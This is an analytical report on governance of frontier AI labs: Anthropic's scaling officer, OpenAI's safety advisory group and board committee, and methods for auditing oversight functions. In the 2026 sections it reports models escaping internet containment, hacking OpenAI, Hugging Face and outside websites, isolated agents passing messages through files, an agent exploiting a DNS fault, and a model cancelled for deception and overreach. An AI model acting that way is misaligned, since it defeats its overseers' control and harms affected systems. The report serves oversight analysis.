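Employees who read the risk reports can also notice errors in them. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

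The explanation is plausible, and 200 people is still a large audience. However, Anthropic's case for its redaction rules relies partly on these readers, who are supposed to object if the public version hides too much. The policy does not specify who chooses them. If most came from the teams that built and tested the models, they would know the subject well but would be reluctant to embarrass their managers. Anthropic could reserve some places for people outside those teams, or have the trust choose a few readers.

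About once a year, an outside organisation must also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This fills part of the gap in outside checks that Gomez and colleagues found in 2025. But the review covers only procedure, so the reviewer can confirm that the chief executive and the officer approved a report without judging whether they should have. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

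Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows what such a check can find. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and it had not designed the tests in one area to show a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking.

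The lapses disclosed in August 2026 were more serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for these chats for 11 months. The classifiers are filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Mowshowitz highlights another disclosure, that a model under evaluation had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases. Three of these involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

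The officer is responsible for overseeing how the policy is implemented, so these failures count against the arrangement. An annual check of signatures and dates would probably have missed them. To catch them, a reviewer would have had to test whether the safeguards described in earlier reports were running, and Anthropic could ask for such a test.

The disclosures also count in the officer's favour. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but came to see the August report as moderately good news because it included alarming facts Anthropic did not have to reveal. An officer who only wanted to protect the company would have had good reason to omit them. GovAI's broader caution still applies, since the reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

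### The post against the five design choices

| Design choice | What the policy grants | What it leaves out | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The board and the trust receive each approved risk report, with internal feedback | Whom the officer answers to, and whether the officer meets directors alone | The officer shares decisions with the chief executive, so the functional line should go to the board |
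| Appointment and removal | Anthropic must maintain the post | Who appoints the officer, for how long, who can remove them and on what grounds | A board vote and removal only for cause would make it harder to replace an officer who refuses |
| Money and staff | The officer oversees whether the policy gets enough resources | The officer's own budget, staff, pay and shares | Reviewers need their own money and experts, or they have to rely on the product teams' tests |
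| Decision rights | The officer approves relevant decisions and, with the chief executive, risk reports | Which decisions are relevant, and what happens if the two disagree | A refusal should hold until a named higher body has decided |
| Access and escalation | The officer receives the draft, the feedback and reports of breaches | Deadlines, a right to order tests and a right to go to the board alone | Written triggers and time limits stop managers from delaying a decision indefinitely |

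The text is strongest on the officer's decision rights and weakest on appointment and removal. That weakness can undo the decision rights, because whoever can replace the officer can get an approval that the current officer refuses to give.

Some of these details may exist in employment contracts or internal rules. The board may already approve the officer's appointment, for instance. But an unpublished protection does less to deter a chief executive, because outsiders will not know if someone breaks it. Anthropic could publish the terms of the post without revealing anything about its models.

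The duty to oversee resources, listed in the third row, lets the officer ask whether the safety teams have enough people and computing power, but it does not let the officer give them more. If the officer asks for 20 more evaluators and the chief executive offers five, the policy has no rule for resolving the difference.

### A co-founder as officer

Both officers named in the 2024 announcement were co-founders. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over that year from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the day-to-day work. The policy does not name the officer or restrict the officer's other roles, so a future chief executive could give the job to the head of sales.

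There is a good case for choosing someone like Kaplan. Unlike NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident, a chief science officer can recognise a weak evaluation and knows whom to ask about it. That officer also hears about a new model when the company starts planning it, months before a reviewer in a separate department would receive a file, and colleagues respond when a founder contacts them.

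A founder is also hard to intimidate. As a co-founder, Kaplan should have a share, alongside Amodei, in the company that will hold 50.1% of most votes. A chief executive would think carefully before dismissing him from any post. This may protect the officer better than a contract clause, but the protection will disappear when an ordinary employee takes over.

The case against Anthropic's arrangement is that its responsible scaling officer is also its chief science officer, so he probably has to check his own decisions. Under the test that the Court of Justice of the European Union set for data protection officers, a conflict of interest depends on what the officer decides in his other post. If the chief science officer helps choose which models Anthropic trains and how, then as responsible scaling officer he has to check his own choices. A chief science officer at an AI company probably can't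 avoid that entirely.

The officer's financial interests and beliefs add to the conflict. As a co-founder, he presumably owns many shares and gains if a new model sells well. He also helped start the company on the theory that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do. He may sincerely believe that a delay would make the world less safe, and that argument is the one most likely to persuade him to approve a doubtful release. The chief executive shares that history, so his second signature is a weaker check than one from someone with a different outlook.

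The German mortgage study suggests that a reviewer with different incentives can improve decisions even without better knowledge. But a file on a new AI model may leave out much more of what a reviewer needs than a mortgage file does. An outsider with good incentives could still approve a dangerous model if its developers had explained away the evidence.

Anthropic could split the role between a senior insider and an independent reviewer. The insider is well placed to make product and research teams follow the policy, find the resources for it, and answer to the board when they don't. This is a management job, and a founder's authority helps. The reviewer should check the result. That person would have no role in building models, hold no shares whose value depended on the next release, and lead a small technical staff with a budget set by the board. The board would appoint and remove the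 reviewer with the trust's consent, and a major release would need approval from both the reviewer and the founder.

The reviewer would know less than the founder and would sometimes delay a harmless model while learning what the founder already knew. Anthropic could limit these delays by giving the reviewer access to a model from the start of training. The head of responsible scaling might be a natural candidate, provided they stopped reporting to the officer whose work they would check.

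## Judging safety advisory groups at OpenAI and other AI developers

At Anthropic, a launch needs the approval of the responsible scaling officer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that reviews risk evidence on the company's most capable models, can only make recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision and may do so without waiting for SAG. A committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, so anyone judging OpenAI's arrangement has to look at both SAG and the board committee.

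The group's powers come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development.

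### From test results to a decision

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. The safety advisory group reads it and decides whether the model has probably crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI expects the group to make its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That may help the group keep the goodwill of the product teams, but it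 also means the reviewers have to consider the launch schedule, which other people at OpenAI already have good reason to protect.

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair, a post that is supposed to rotate, makes any final decision the group needs. If four members think a model's safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the chair can still recommend release, and nothing in the appendix requires anyone to tell leadership that the other four objected.

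Leadership makes every final decision on a launch and accepts the remaining risk. It can act without the safety advisory group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The appendix does not restrict whom the chief executive may delegate the decision to, so it could go to the executive in charge of the product.

The group does make the final decision on a few questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear, which makes it harder to avoid a review by reclassifying a product.

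OpenAI promises to document its safety advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and compare it with what the company did. But leadership does not have to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for launching a major model, but these need not include the group's view.

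OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but Anthropic requires separate approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when an argument about a rival's conduct plays a major role in the decision. OpenAI uses its ordinary process, so the executive who wants to relax the safeguards can also decide that the conditions are met.

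The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion as a tracked category, ten days before OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The old category might not have covered flattery either, but the company's most formal safety review had no clear role in a launch that its own testers disliked.

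### What changed in 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses a much lower threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. OpenAI has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that judgement. The group's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate", which seems to allow OpenAI to write it without a recommendation from the group.

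The new document did not give the group more power. It refers readers to Appendix B for details on who decides, and OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The board's safety committee oversees material changes to the new document.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI started to rewrite the Preparedness Framework in August because a forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new version does not seem to be out yet, since it is not among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page. The 2025 rules on who decides are therefore probably still in force.

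The delay matters because, in the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a model at the Critical level. It promised to halt further development until it had, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to do so and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI thus appears to have published the standard in the same post that announced a model had to meet it.

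The standard may be a good one, but it is unclear whether the group reviews changes to it. Under Appendix B, the group reviews changes to the framework before leadership decides on them, and OpenAI sets this standard elsewhere. OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on both the requirements and the launch, whereas in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, the official who wants the vessel to sail cannot write or relax the requirements.

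OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a further change, in which OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. The table follows the summary in a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where OpenAI uses the model | What it mainly relies on |
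|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems for training and testing | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public and other organisations | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

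Reviewing a model before employees use it is important because a review held only before public release would come after months of internal use. OpenAI describes moving a model out of isolation as a big change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

However, the group's part in these reviews is vague. It "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. If the group's involvement is optional, somebody has to decide when to consult it, and that person could be in a hurry. OpenAI could make the group's role clear by requiring its recommendation whenever a model at or near a threshold leaves isolation.

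The November document also gives the group one new power. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about whether to publish it, the group decides. This gives the group real authority over disclosures that could embarrass the company.

### The group against the five design choices

| Design choice | What OpenAI's documents grant | What they leave out | What would strengthen it |
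|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The group advises leadership, and the board's safety committee can demand reports from leadership | A direct line from the group to that committee | Send each recommendation to both at the same time |
| Appointment and removal | One-year terms, which leadership can renew | Any role for the board, and any limit on removing a member early | Let the board's committee approve appointments and removals |
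| Money and staff | Leadership funds the framework, and the group may seek outside expert opinion | A budget and staff for the group, and rules on members' other jobs and pay | A small permanent staff, paid from a budget that the board approves |
| Decision rights | Final say on unclear cases of coverage and on disputes over disclosing incidents; advice on launches | A duty on leadership to answer the advice | At least a written answer, and for the most dangerous models a hold |
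| Access and escalation | Both reports, and the right to ask for further tests | Deadlines, a record of dissent and a right to go to the board | Let any member take an objection to the board's committee |

The group is strongest on access to information. It receives a structured file, can ask for further evidence, and can invite outsiders to check what the company's staff have told it. Credit Suisse's credit risk managers had less access, because they had to ask a team inside the business they were checking to run stress tests.

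Appointment is the weakest point. A member who objects to a launch may later depend on the same executives for reappointment. OpenAI describes the members as leaders from across the company, so a member who lost the seat would keep their main job. But if a member runs a team that builds or sells the models, the group's reviews will cover that member's own decisions. The EU's test for data protection officers would rule out holding both roles. OpenAI could apply that test launch by launch and have members step aside when their own team's product is under review.

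### Should the group have a veto?

Keeping a safety group advisory has two advantages: faster decisions and clearer responsibility. On Sunday, September 20, 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them had reached the internet. Requiring a committee's consent for every safety decision could have delayed the stop. A chief executive who decides alone also cannot later say that the committee approved the launch, and the board knows whom to hold to account. Members of a committee with a veto may each assume that someone else has studied the alarming parts of a report.

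Advisers may also be franker than people with a veto. Norman and colleagues found that internal auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the audience with more power to act. A group member may find it easier to write up a bad finding if they know it will lead to a discussion rather than a cancelled launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI developers' safety practices, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad assessment of risks, but recommends that it remove leadership's power to override its safety advisory group. Those strengths make the override more important, because good evidence is of little use if the person who wants to launch can set it aside without giving a reason.

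The recommendation seems right for the most dangerous models, but it would not achieve much by itself. Leadership chooses the members and the chair, so it could respond to a refusal by appointing a more agreeable chair. OpenAI would have to change the appointment rules first. It would also need an appeals process, since a small group of employees can be wrong and, without one, nobody else at the company could correct them.

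The present rule lets leadership stop or start something without waiting for the group, but the speed argument supports only the power to stop, because leadership rarely has an equally urgent reason to start something. OpenAI could therefore give up the power to start. The chief executive could still pause training at any time without asking anyone, but if the group found a model's safeguards inadequate, the release would wait until the board's committee had heard both sides. For smaller launches, leadership would only need to answer the group in writing and copy the board's committee.

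### The board committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Altman used to be a member. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

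The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public mission as well as profit. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, and they obtained several terms in return:

- The committee stays with the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
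- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

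The first term lets the committee hold back a model even if it passes every test, as long as the members find the evidence unconvincing. OpenAI's testers had no such right when they had only a feeling that GPT-4o was off. The terms are also harder to abandon than a company policy because two state officials agreed to them and can object if OpenAI breaks them.

The committee is less independent than the terms suggest. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company. Committee members have no bonuses at stake, but a delayed launch that lowers the company's value also reduces the money the Foundation can spend on its charitable work.

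A more practical weakness is that a release does not need the committee's consent. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, which the board can reverse. If neither acts, the launch goes ahead. Committee members have to learn of a problem, understand it and agree to act, possibly within days. The people best placed to warn them are on an advisory group with no stated right to approach them. Credit Suisse's risk managers also had a veto that they had to choose to use, and they never used it.

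Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish how many releases it examines each year and how many it delays without revealing product secrets.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but warns that these numbers are only a personal judgement. Christiano thinks neither OpenAI nor the rest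 of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano is an unusual choice for a committee that can stop a company's products. Christiano can read a technical safety argument without relying on the executives who present it, and has publicly said that developers should slow down when necessary. As Abbott and colleagues found among internal auditors, competence and independence help most when the same people have both. If Christiano has not also joined the company's board, the appointment seems to have met the requirement for a second Foundation director without a seat on that board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

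But the power belongs to the committee, and one member may not be able to use it alone. Christiano says the appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the new member's effect will be hard to assess while the committee's work stays confidential.

### Who decided what in 2026

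OpenAI made several costly safety decisions in the second half of 2026, after an embarrassing failure in an internal cybersecurity test that July. One of its models got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software service, and reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

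OpenAI did not plan to release the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, so no one could have prevented the break-in by vetoing a release. A release veto covers only the last of the three stages, and the damage occurred in the first.

The table lists the decisions that followed, and its last column shows what OpenAI does not appear to have published. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate had the final say on the release decisions.

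| Announced or begun | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold | Astra might reach the Critical level, and monitoring had to improve | Who ordered the pause, and whether the group had asked for it |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and set conditions for releasing it | More evidence about its hacking ability | The group's recommendation, and whether the board's committee examined the release beforehand |
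| September 20 | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 | A model in training had reached the internet | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |
| September 28 | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Whether the group or the committee had objected before leadership decided |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards successful attempts, is the part of training in which OpenAI's models have been hardest to contain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the largest run as on hold in August while the company strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI also accepted a computing overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring. These measures suggest that OpenAI wanted to do more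 than look careful, since it could have done that with smaller ones.

An independent reviewer mattered most in the clearance of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had never before released a model rated Critical. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It concluded that stronger safeguards made the release acceptable, and its framework required its safety advisory group to assess those safeguards and make a recommendation. Publishing the group's reasoning would have strengthened OpenAI's case if the group was confident in the safeguards, but if leadership overrode its doubts, the board's committee needed to know before the launch.

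*The September pause.* During a training task that involved searching, an agent found a DNS fault and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The delay therefore came after the warning had reached someone.

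OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and the software alerts the security staff. An automatic stop handles a runaway job better than any committee, since nobody has to find the courage to escalate. The system does not determine who may restart the work. Restarting involves more judgement and comes under more commercial pressure than stopping, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, suggests how to handle it. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. The people who run the training would then have to show that it is safe, as shipyards do in the Navy's programme. For this to work, OpenAI has to name someone outside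 the training team who can find the documentation inadequate.

OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on a Monday. OpenAI went ahead with other 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra.

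The Preparedness Framework gave the group grounds to object to such a model. A team can argue for releasing a highly capable model by showing that it has minimal signs of deception or scheming, and poor results on alignment tests would undermine that argument. So the framework may have worked as designed. It is also possible that Jain's staff persuaded Altman directly, or that he did not need persuading less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The cancellation came in the middle of the September pause, when an October release may already have looked difficult and so been easier to give up.

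Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The cautious decisions in the table are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept delays in the autumn of 2026, but weak evidence that the group has leverage, because leadership might have made the same decisions without it. A dated recommendation from the group, made before leadership decided, would help show whether the group made a difference. OpenAI could publish one a few months after each major launch, with a sentence on whether leadership followed it.

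### Protection for staff below the top

The advisory group and the board's committee both depend on the employees who run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. More importantly, Appendix B lets leadership reorganise the staff who produce the evidence without asking the advisory group or the board's committee. Both bodies could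 at least have a right to comment first on how a reorganisation would affect the reviews.

Appendix B does not protect individual employees either. Suppose OpenAI dismissed a researcher for sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator, and the researcher said the real reason was an unwelcome finding. Outsiders could not tell who was right. If OpenAI was right, its researchers need a clearer rule about what they may share with evaluators, and if not, it used the confidentiality rule as a pretext. In either case it would help if someone outside management, such as the SSC, reviewed the evidence before the dismissal took effect. The Preparedness Framework lets employees raise concerns under a separate policy, but it offers no such review. Even a justified dismissal could discourage open disagreement if OpenAI handled it badly, and that would weaken the advisory group, which sees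 only what staff are willing to write down.

### Committees at other developers

Other large developers describe their committees in less detail. Their frameworks change often, so readers judging one of these companies should check for a version newer than the 2025 one compared here.

Google DeepMind's wording is the strongest because it requires approval, whereas OpenAI's group gives advice. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a passage requiring "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the company's plan for dealing with the risk when a model reaches an alert threshold. The passage introduces the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so it does not commit Google to using any particular one. A council of senior researchers and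 a council of compliance executives might well reach different conclusions about the same plan, so a manager who can choose between them has some influence over the answer. Approving a plan for responding to the risk is also not quite the same as approving a launch.

Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the assessment and a recommendation. Their role may put them further from a product's sales targets than a chief executive would be. Microsoft also makes the process subject to internal audit and board oversight, which gives the third line at least a formal role.

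Under Meta's framework from the same month, reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk, and a leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement but has no named committee, terms of office or stated role for the board. xAI's August 2025 framework relies on individual risk owners, employees responsible for reducing particular risks. An owner is easier to hold accountable than a committee, but someone who has spent months reducing a risk is badly placed to judge whether it has been reduced enough.

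Of these arrangements, only OpenAI's includes a board committee, the SSC, whose power to halt a release rests on terms agreed with public officials. But OpenAI's advisory group has less formal power than Google DeepMind's councils. The easiest way to make up the difference would be to send every finding of inadequate safeguards straight to the SSC and hold the release until the committee answers. The advisory group would then not need a final veto of its own.

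## Testing whether the powers work in practice

A company's published rules show what its oversight function may do. To find out whether the function uses those powers, and whether anyone listens, a tester has to follow specific decisions through the company and see what happened to the function's objections.

When American prosecutors decide how to treat a company whose employees broke the law, they consider whether its compliance programme worked or was only a "paper program". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them a long list of questions for this purpose, and according to Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, it still guided assessments in 2026. Many of the questions are about what has happened in practice, so a company cannot answer them by handing over its charter. They include whether a compliance concern has ever stopped or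 changed a deal, whether the company has refused requests for staff or money and on what grounds, and whether senior managers sit in when compliance officers meet directors.

The department sets no pass mark, because what is enough depends on a company's size, structure and risks. The questions are therefore most useful as a guide to which records to collect.

### Following decisions through the company

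The tester should start with the business's own list of product releases, contracts or deals from the past year and compare it with the function's files. Any decision that needed a review and did not get one is a finding. The function's files alone would not reveal the missing review. For example, the quality unit at the drug company that released the lidocaine cream might have had no record of that batch. If the list is too long to check fully, the tester can check the largest decisions and a random sample of the rest. The company should not choose the sample.

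For each decision, the tester orders the dates: when the business began planning, when it told the oversight function, when the function had a complete file, when the function objected and who answered, and when the company decided. Emails and document histories are better evidence than forms, which people can fill in afterwards. If a company announced a product on May 1 and the safety team finished its review on May 6, the review probably didn't influence the launch, however thorough it was.

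This shows what happens to objections, but it misses problems that nobody raised. To find those, the tester picks a few recalls, accidents or near misses and works backwards from each one. The Justice Department asks whether earlier audit reports or complaints had given the company a chance to detect the misconduct, and why the company missed that chance.

Finally, the tester interviews junior reviewers, product managers and the previous head of the function separately. Junior reviewers may know of concerns that were never recorded, and a former head has less to lose by being frank. The tester asks about fear as well as procedure, because people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it, as Boeing's surveys showed.

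### Six records to request

| Record | What a bad answer looks like | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Override log, with names and reasons | There is no log, or every entry reads "risk accepted" | The function has rarely refused anything |
| Time from notice to decision | The function usually hears of a launch days before it happens | The launch was a small update to a product already reviewed |
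| Findings closed late, with their original deadlines | The most serious findings stay open longest, or managers keep moving the deadlines | The repair needs a new system, and a temporary safeguard is working |
| Budget and staff requested, and what the company granted | The workload doubled and the company refused more staff without giving reasons | The function could not have used everything it asked for |
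| Turnover of heads, with dates and next jobs | Several heads left soon after a dispute | They retired or won promotion elsewhere |
| Private sessions with the board | There were none, or an executive stayed in the room | The head has only just started |

Averages and overall rates can hide the cases that matter. If a safety team gets 30 days for each of eight reviews and one day for each of two others, the average is about 24 days, but the two rushed reviews may have covered the most important launches of the year. A company that closes 36 of 40 findings on time can report a rate of 90% to its board even if the four late findings are the only serious ones.

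An override log may be empty because the function refused nothing, or because managers settled disputes in conversation before anyone recorded a refusal. To find out which, the tester can search the reviewers' emails for objections and check how each one was resolved.

A team's total headcount can also hide a shortage of staff for a particular task. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Bosch Delineation* describes the US trade compliance team at Bosch, a German engineering company. Only one employee worked mainly on advice about American export controls, and a second helped part-time. They advised the company's central trade compliance function in Germany as well as its businesses outside the United States. The other team members dealt mostly with customs and tariffs.

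The budget record should include what the business spent over the same period. The U.S. Department of Justice asks whether a company devotes much better technology to finding market opportunities than to detecting risks. At an AI developer, the tester could compare the computing power available for training models with the amount safety reviewers can use without asking the product team. No ratio is correct, but the company should be able to explain a widening gap. If a function has stopped asking for more staff, the tester should also check why, since its head may have given up.

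Asking directors for one thing they learned in a private board session, and what they did about it, is more informative than counting the sessions, which shows only that they took place.

Outsiders will rarely get these records, but they can ask the company to publish how many launches it reviewed, how many objections it received and overrode, and how much notice reviewers had. A refusal is weak evidence of a problem, because most companies keep such figures private. Outsiders can also compare the dates of published safety reports with launch dates, talk to former staff, and read court filings, which made public the emails about Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters.

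### Why the number of vetoes misleads

The most obvious figure to request is how often the function has blocked something. Twelve launch reviews without a block are too few to show that a safety team lacks power. A team that blocks one launch in ten, on average, has a 28% chance of blocking none of 12 (0.9^12).

After 12 reviews without a block, the true block rate could still be as high as about 22%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of 12 reviews without a block would happen only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). This assumes that every launch has the same chance of being blocked and that one review does not affect the next. After 60 reviews without a block, the upper limit would fall to about 5%.

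More reviews would not show how many bad proposals the veto deters, because product teams may fix or drop those proposals before review. Imagine that product teams used to propose 12 launches a year, three of them too dangerous to approve. Once the safety team has a veto, the product teams fix two of the three and drop the other. The safety team then blocks nothing, although its veto has changed a quarter of the year's decisions. A timid safety team that approved all 12 original launches would also have blocked nothing.

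Frequent vetoes can also be a bad sign. They may mean that product teams do not understand the standard, or that they hear the reviewers' views too late to change anything.

Reviewers may refuse few proposals because they deter bad ones or because they are weak. To find out which, the tester can compare the first draft of a proposal with the version that reached the reviewers, and ask product managers what they changed because they expected an objection. Managers may exaggerate to please the reviewers, so dated documents are better evidence than recollections. The Justice Department asks about deals that were stopped, modified or examined further because of compliance concerns, which captures more of a function's influence than counting refusals.

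### Finding the weakest step

An oversight function stops a bad decision only if someone notices the problem, raises it, gets it to the person who decides, and prevails. The chance of stopping the decision is the product of the chances of these four steps. The figures below are invented.

| Company | Notice | Raise | Reach the decider | Prevail | Chance of stopping a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
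| Skilled reviewers, advice only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Skilled reviewers with a veto | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Weak reviewers, advice only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Weak reviewers with a veto | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 17% |

The veto adds 20 percentage points where the reviewers are skilled and less than eight where they are weak. The company with weak reviewers would gain more from hiring better ones than from the veto. If better reviewers raised its chance of noticing a bad decision from 0.3 to 0.8, it would stop 25% of bad decisions without a veto. In general, the step with the lowest figure has the most room for improvement.

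The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is probably untrue of real problems. Suppose half of all bad decisions have an obvious fault. Reviewers have a 90% chance of noticing it and, if they do, a 90% chance of winning the argument about it. The other half have a subtle fault, and both chances are 10%. The average chance is 50% for each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The company would actually get through both steps in 41% of all cases, but in only 1% of those with a subtle fault.

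Changing one step can also change another. A veto may encourage staff to speak up because doing so is now worth the trouble. If the chance of raising a problem rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the skilled reviewers with a veto would stop 58% of bad decisions. But in the experiment by Norman and colleagues, internal auditors became more guarded when their audience was more powerful. If a similar effect cut the chance of raising a problem to 0.4, the reviewers would stop 26% of bad decisions, and the veto would have made almost no difference.

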